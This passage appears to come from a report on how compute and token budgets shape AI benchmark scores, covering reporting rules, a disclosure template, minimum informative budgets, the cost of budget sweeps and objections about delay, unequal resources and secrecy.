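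| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, in OpenAI's release table | 61.2 | 65.7 | −4.5 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 5 | 57 | 49 | 8 |

Astra went from behind Fable 5.1 to well ahead of it after Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests, although neither model had changed. Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 on version 4.3 to $6.24 on the Artificial Analysis page that gives its score as 57, and Fable 5.1's rose from $7.63 to $12.99. The ratio between the two costs changed much less, from 2.3 to 2.1, so relative costs may carry over between versions better than scores do.

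The same mistake is possible with the Claude models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65. Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon, which had scored 59 on version 5, so its 65 should be compared with Fable 5.1's 49. Comparing it with the 65.7 for Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table would wrongly suggest a slight decline.

A comparison on unequal budgets can still show which model is better if the worse-performing model had the larger budget, as with the prompt injection rates of Sol and Opus 5. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and Sol solved 68.7% within four, so Astra is better at this test. Measuring how much better requires matched figures, which OpenAI also gives. Astra solved 88.0% and Sol 55.9% with one attempt,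 and Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7% with four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so its lower score means it kept failing most of the tasks it failed the first time.

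## What do reporting rules require, and who can afford to comply?

Reporting the compute budget used to get a score costs a tester almost nothing, but measuring the score over a range of large budgets can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Existing rules and guidance mostly call for only the budget to be reported, and nearly all of them are voluntary.

### One legal duty and several voluntary guides

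The strongest duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply, but they must evaluate their models whether or not they sign. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

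Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility all depend on compute budgets. Internal validity means roughly that a result reflects what the tester meant to measure. If a low score comes from a token cap, it doesn't reflect a lack of ability. External validity means that the result carries over to real use, where a customer or an attacker may use a far larger compute budget than the tester did. Nobody can reproduce a score without knowing the compute limit used in the test.

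The American guidance is voluntary. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group interested in credentials for AI agents, praises the draft for covering limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run every task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because an average doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time.

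NAAIMES based its July 2026 document for outside testers on the NIST draft. It asks testers to report the reasoning effort next to the result and reminds them that a success rate at k attempts depends on the number of attempts. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and rejected, which would show how much elicitation they did to get the score. To keep this tuning from inflating the score, NAAIMES suggests adjusting settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting the score on the rest.

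That split would make final scores on small agent tests imprecise. It would leave only 14 to 21 of AISI's 71 cyber tasks for the final score. With one run per task and a 50% success rate, the standard error would be 11 to 13 points, about as large as the gain from a tenfold budget on FrontierMath. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb. The document also excludes agent evaluations from its scope and refers readers to AISI for inference scaling, so it gives the least guidance on the long tasks that a cap is most likely to cut short.

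*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a voluntary reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a published report, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it excludes the cyber tests, where larger compute budgets have made some of the clearest differences to results.

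*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, by Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, describes the EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project as a shared format for results, with software that checks files and converts logs from common testing programs. Complete logs let other researchers count the tokens a run used. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs to recalculate the cost of its runs. For one run of 50 software tasks, the published cost was $489.29 and the recalculated cost was $41.76. The 11.7-fold difference came from how the two calculations treated cached text.

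Research on AI agents that plan experiments and write papers has the same weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists inference-budget accounting among the field's reporting gaps. Of the 24 working systems it examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The paper also checked whether researchers disclosed how they selected a result, because they may present the best of many attempts. If an agent made 20 attempts and its developers show one, the real budget was 20 times what the reader sees.

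A standard template could include a line for the compute budget. NIST published a first version of its draft templates in July, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

### A disclosure in seven lines

Comparing two scores requires roughly seven facts about each. The table lists these facts for one result from the AISI study, the average score of six models on Humanity's Last Exam. The details come from McFadyen and colleagues.

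| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6; GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 |
| Tasks and grading | 100 questions, none multiple-choice, graded by GPT-4o-mini |
| Harness | One simple loop for all models, no tools, compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Reasoning effort | "xhigh" for Claude, "high" for GPT, with 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
| Limit, and what counts towards it | 5 million tokens per run, including input, output and reasoning but not the grader's tokens; a run also ends after three equivalent answers in a row |
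| Attempts and feedback | Five runs per question with feedback on correctness and five without; up to 999 answers per run, of which the best counts |
| Score at the limit and at a smaller budget | 41.7% at 5 million tokens, 29.8% at 64,000 |

The line on attempts and feedback makes the biggest difference here. Submitting further answers multiplied the success rate by 1.39 without feedback and by 2.03 with it. Together with the percentage-point gains reported earlier, these factors imply that the models scored about 24% on their first answer, 33% on their best answer without feedback and 50% on their best answer with it. The published 41.7% is an average of the last two. If another tester reported 35% for a new model that gave one answer per question, that model would look worse than these six, even though it beat their first-answer score by about 11 points.

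A reader can use the last line to roughly compare results obtained with different budgets. The two scores differ by 6.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so these models would average about 35% with 500,000 tokens. Another model that scored 40% with 500,000 tokens under otherwise identical conditions is probably better, even though its headline score is lower. The estimate becomes less reliable as the gap between the budgets grows, because scores may not rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase.

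Testers also have to state what they count toward the budget, since practice varies. *When Agents Slow Down* counts cached input in its budget of 100 million tokens, so the agent uses up part of its budget each time it rereads old text. A tester who excluded cached input could give an agent many more turns under the same token limit. To compare costs as well as scores, a reader needs an eighth line with the average spending per task and the date of the prices.

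All this would fit in a footnote. The tester had to choose most of these settings before starting. Only the score at a smaller budget might need extra work, and a tester can usually get it from the existing runs.

### Minimum informative budgets

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to go further and publish whole curves. They also ask them to describe the protocol explicitly and to compare successive model generations over a large shared range of budgets. A shared range prevents a developer from showing results for its new model up to 100 million tokens and for its old one only up to 1 million.

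Testers who report a curve of results across budgets still have to choose the largest budget to test. AISI plans to set it using a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which a larger budget doesn't let the model solve more tasks. One way to find that point would be to keep doubling the budget until there are no new tasks that the model solves in at least two of five runs.

A rule that lets testers stop raising the token budget once results stop improving could fail on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only completions would see no improvement between 10 million and 20 million tokens and stop too early. Counting each completed step would reduce this risk.

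No single minimum budget would suit every test. HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, while capture-the-flag scores were still rising at 50 million. The minimum also depends on the model. Of the five models that attempted The Last Ones, the oldest and the newest levelled off before 100 million tokens, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the steps. The three in between were still improving, so a budget chosen by testing only the oldest model would have been too small for them.

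AISI found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. This suggests a starting token budget of a few million if the longest task takes a skilled person an hour, and billions if it takes a week. Individual tasks vary widely, so the tester would still have to check whether scores had levelled off as the budget grew.

### What a sweep costs

The cost of a sweep is simple to estimate:

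cost = tasks × repeats × models × cost per run

The table uses AISI's average of about $10 per run, which comes from cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Sweep | Runs | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 71 cyber tasks, 5 repeats, 1 model | 355 | $3,550 |
| The same for 10 models | 3,550 | $35,500 |
| The AISI study's 398 tasks on five benchmarks, 5 repeats, 2 feedback conditions, 6 models | 23,880 | $238,800 |

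The last figure is only a rough guide to what AISI spent, because the token limits on those five benchmarks ranged from 5 million to 30 million and two of the benchmarks involved no tools.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. At $10 each, the runs would have cost $217,300. *When Agents Slow Down* gave each of four agents five sessions of 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems, a total of 28 billion tokens. Those 280 sessions used about eleven times as many tokens as the leaderboard's 21,730 runs, if both totals count cached text the same way. The compute budget limited the study to 14 problems.

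Large budgets and repeated runs are what make a curve of results against budget expensive. Adding points at smaller budgets costs little. Suppose a run of 50 million tokens costs $10 and cost is proportional to budget. Separate runs at 5 million and 500,000 tokens then cost another $1 and $0.10, so three points cost 11% more than one. Even if the tester halves the budget at each step, the total stays below twice the cost of the largest run. Taking the results for smaller budgets from the long runs, as AISI did, adds no cost.

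Repeating a test multiplies its cost. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that running the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. They estimate that one agent's pass through PaperBench costs roughly $9,500, including grading, so three passes for each of six agents would cost about $171,000. Some tests cost less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a median cost of about $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks.

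Good test tasks can also cost far more than the tokens used to run them. In July 2026, testers told Axios that larger tests were becoming too expensive to build and run. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost at least 140 times as much as one model's runs on AISI's 71 tasks.

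### Cheaper ways to get a curve

The obvious way to reduce computing is to test on fewer tasks. For older question-and-answer benchmarks, Ghosh and colleagues cite work that cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models nearly unchanged. For agents, they report cutting it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, by keeping tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

But a subset that preserves rankings at one budget can misrepresent how scores change with budget. Filtering by past success rates removes the hardest tasks, which often need a large budget. Random selection can also miss these tasks, though the problem is milder. Six of AISI's 71 cyber tasks (about 8%) needed more than 10 million tokens. A random subset of 20 tasks would include one or two of the six on average, but about 13% of the time it would include none, and the curve would appear to stop rising at 10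 million tokens.

Another method is to test every model with a small budget and spend more only on the leaders. But the first round could eliminate a model like the invented B, which trails A at 1 million tokens but leads at 100 million. It would be safer to run every model on all the tasks with a moderate budget, then give a larger budget only to the tasks that model failed. Testers who save the state of each run can continue it later instead of starting again.

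Compaction also saves money, cutting the cost of the Terminal-Bench runs in *CliffCompaction* by more than a third. But it changes the harness, so the tester needs to know whether it also changed the score. To limit costs, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested compaction on only four models and a few tasks from each of three benchmarks, and it warns that other harnesses may behave differently.

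Testers can also forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. These forecasts can be accurate over a fourfold increase in budget, as one was for Claude Opus 5.5 on Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark. But they can be badly wrong when a model has not yet succeeded even once, as on The Last Ones. Testers will therefore still need some long runs on the hardest tasks, if only to check the forecasts.

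### Delay, unequal resources and secrecy

Requiring full curves for an ordinary product benchmark needn't delay a release, because the developer can release the model with scores at small budgets and add the rest of the curve later. Developers' objection that full curves would cause delays is stronger for a dangerous-capability test whose result decides whether to release the model at all, because they can't postpone part of that test until after the release.

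Outside testers may run out of time before they run out of money. One model's 355 runs on AISI's cyber suite could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. On a connection that allowed 1 million tokens per minute, the runs could take twelve days but cost only about $3,550. Testers who get a few days and share one such connection couldn't finish them. A developer could solve this by raising the usage limit or giving access earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research wants outside testing during training for a different reason, which is that a dangerous model could do harm before release. But developers give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. Such testers may hesitate to report that they had too little time.

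Requiring full curves would also favour rich testers. Ghosh and colleagues say universities, government institutes and journalists are already being priced out of independent testing, which leaves more of the testing to the companies that build the models. If only curves up to 50 million tokens counted, more testers would drop out. A better rule would require everyone to state their budget, but require large budgets only where a safety decision depends on them. A university group could then contribute sound results at 1 million tokens, and others could extend them from shared logs without paying for the same runs again.

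Leaving budgets out of reports doesn't help poorer testers or developers either. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. If costs are missing, a developer with little money gets no credit for reaching a similar score at about a ninth of the cost, while a richer developer can keep spending until its score goes up.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing token counts than to publishing everything about a run. Customers already see how many tokens they pay for, and a cap on a public benchmark reveals nothing about how customers use the product. Developers have more reason to protect the design of an unreleased harness or the amount of compute they used per task in training, but average spending at list prices reveals neither. Developers can confidentially disclose details that are too sensitive to publish.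 *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Such disclosure lets a government check a safety claim, but the public can't compare the scores unless the developer also publishes the budget.
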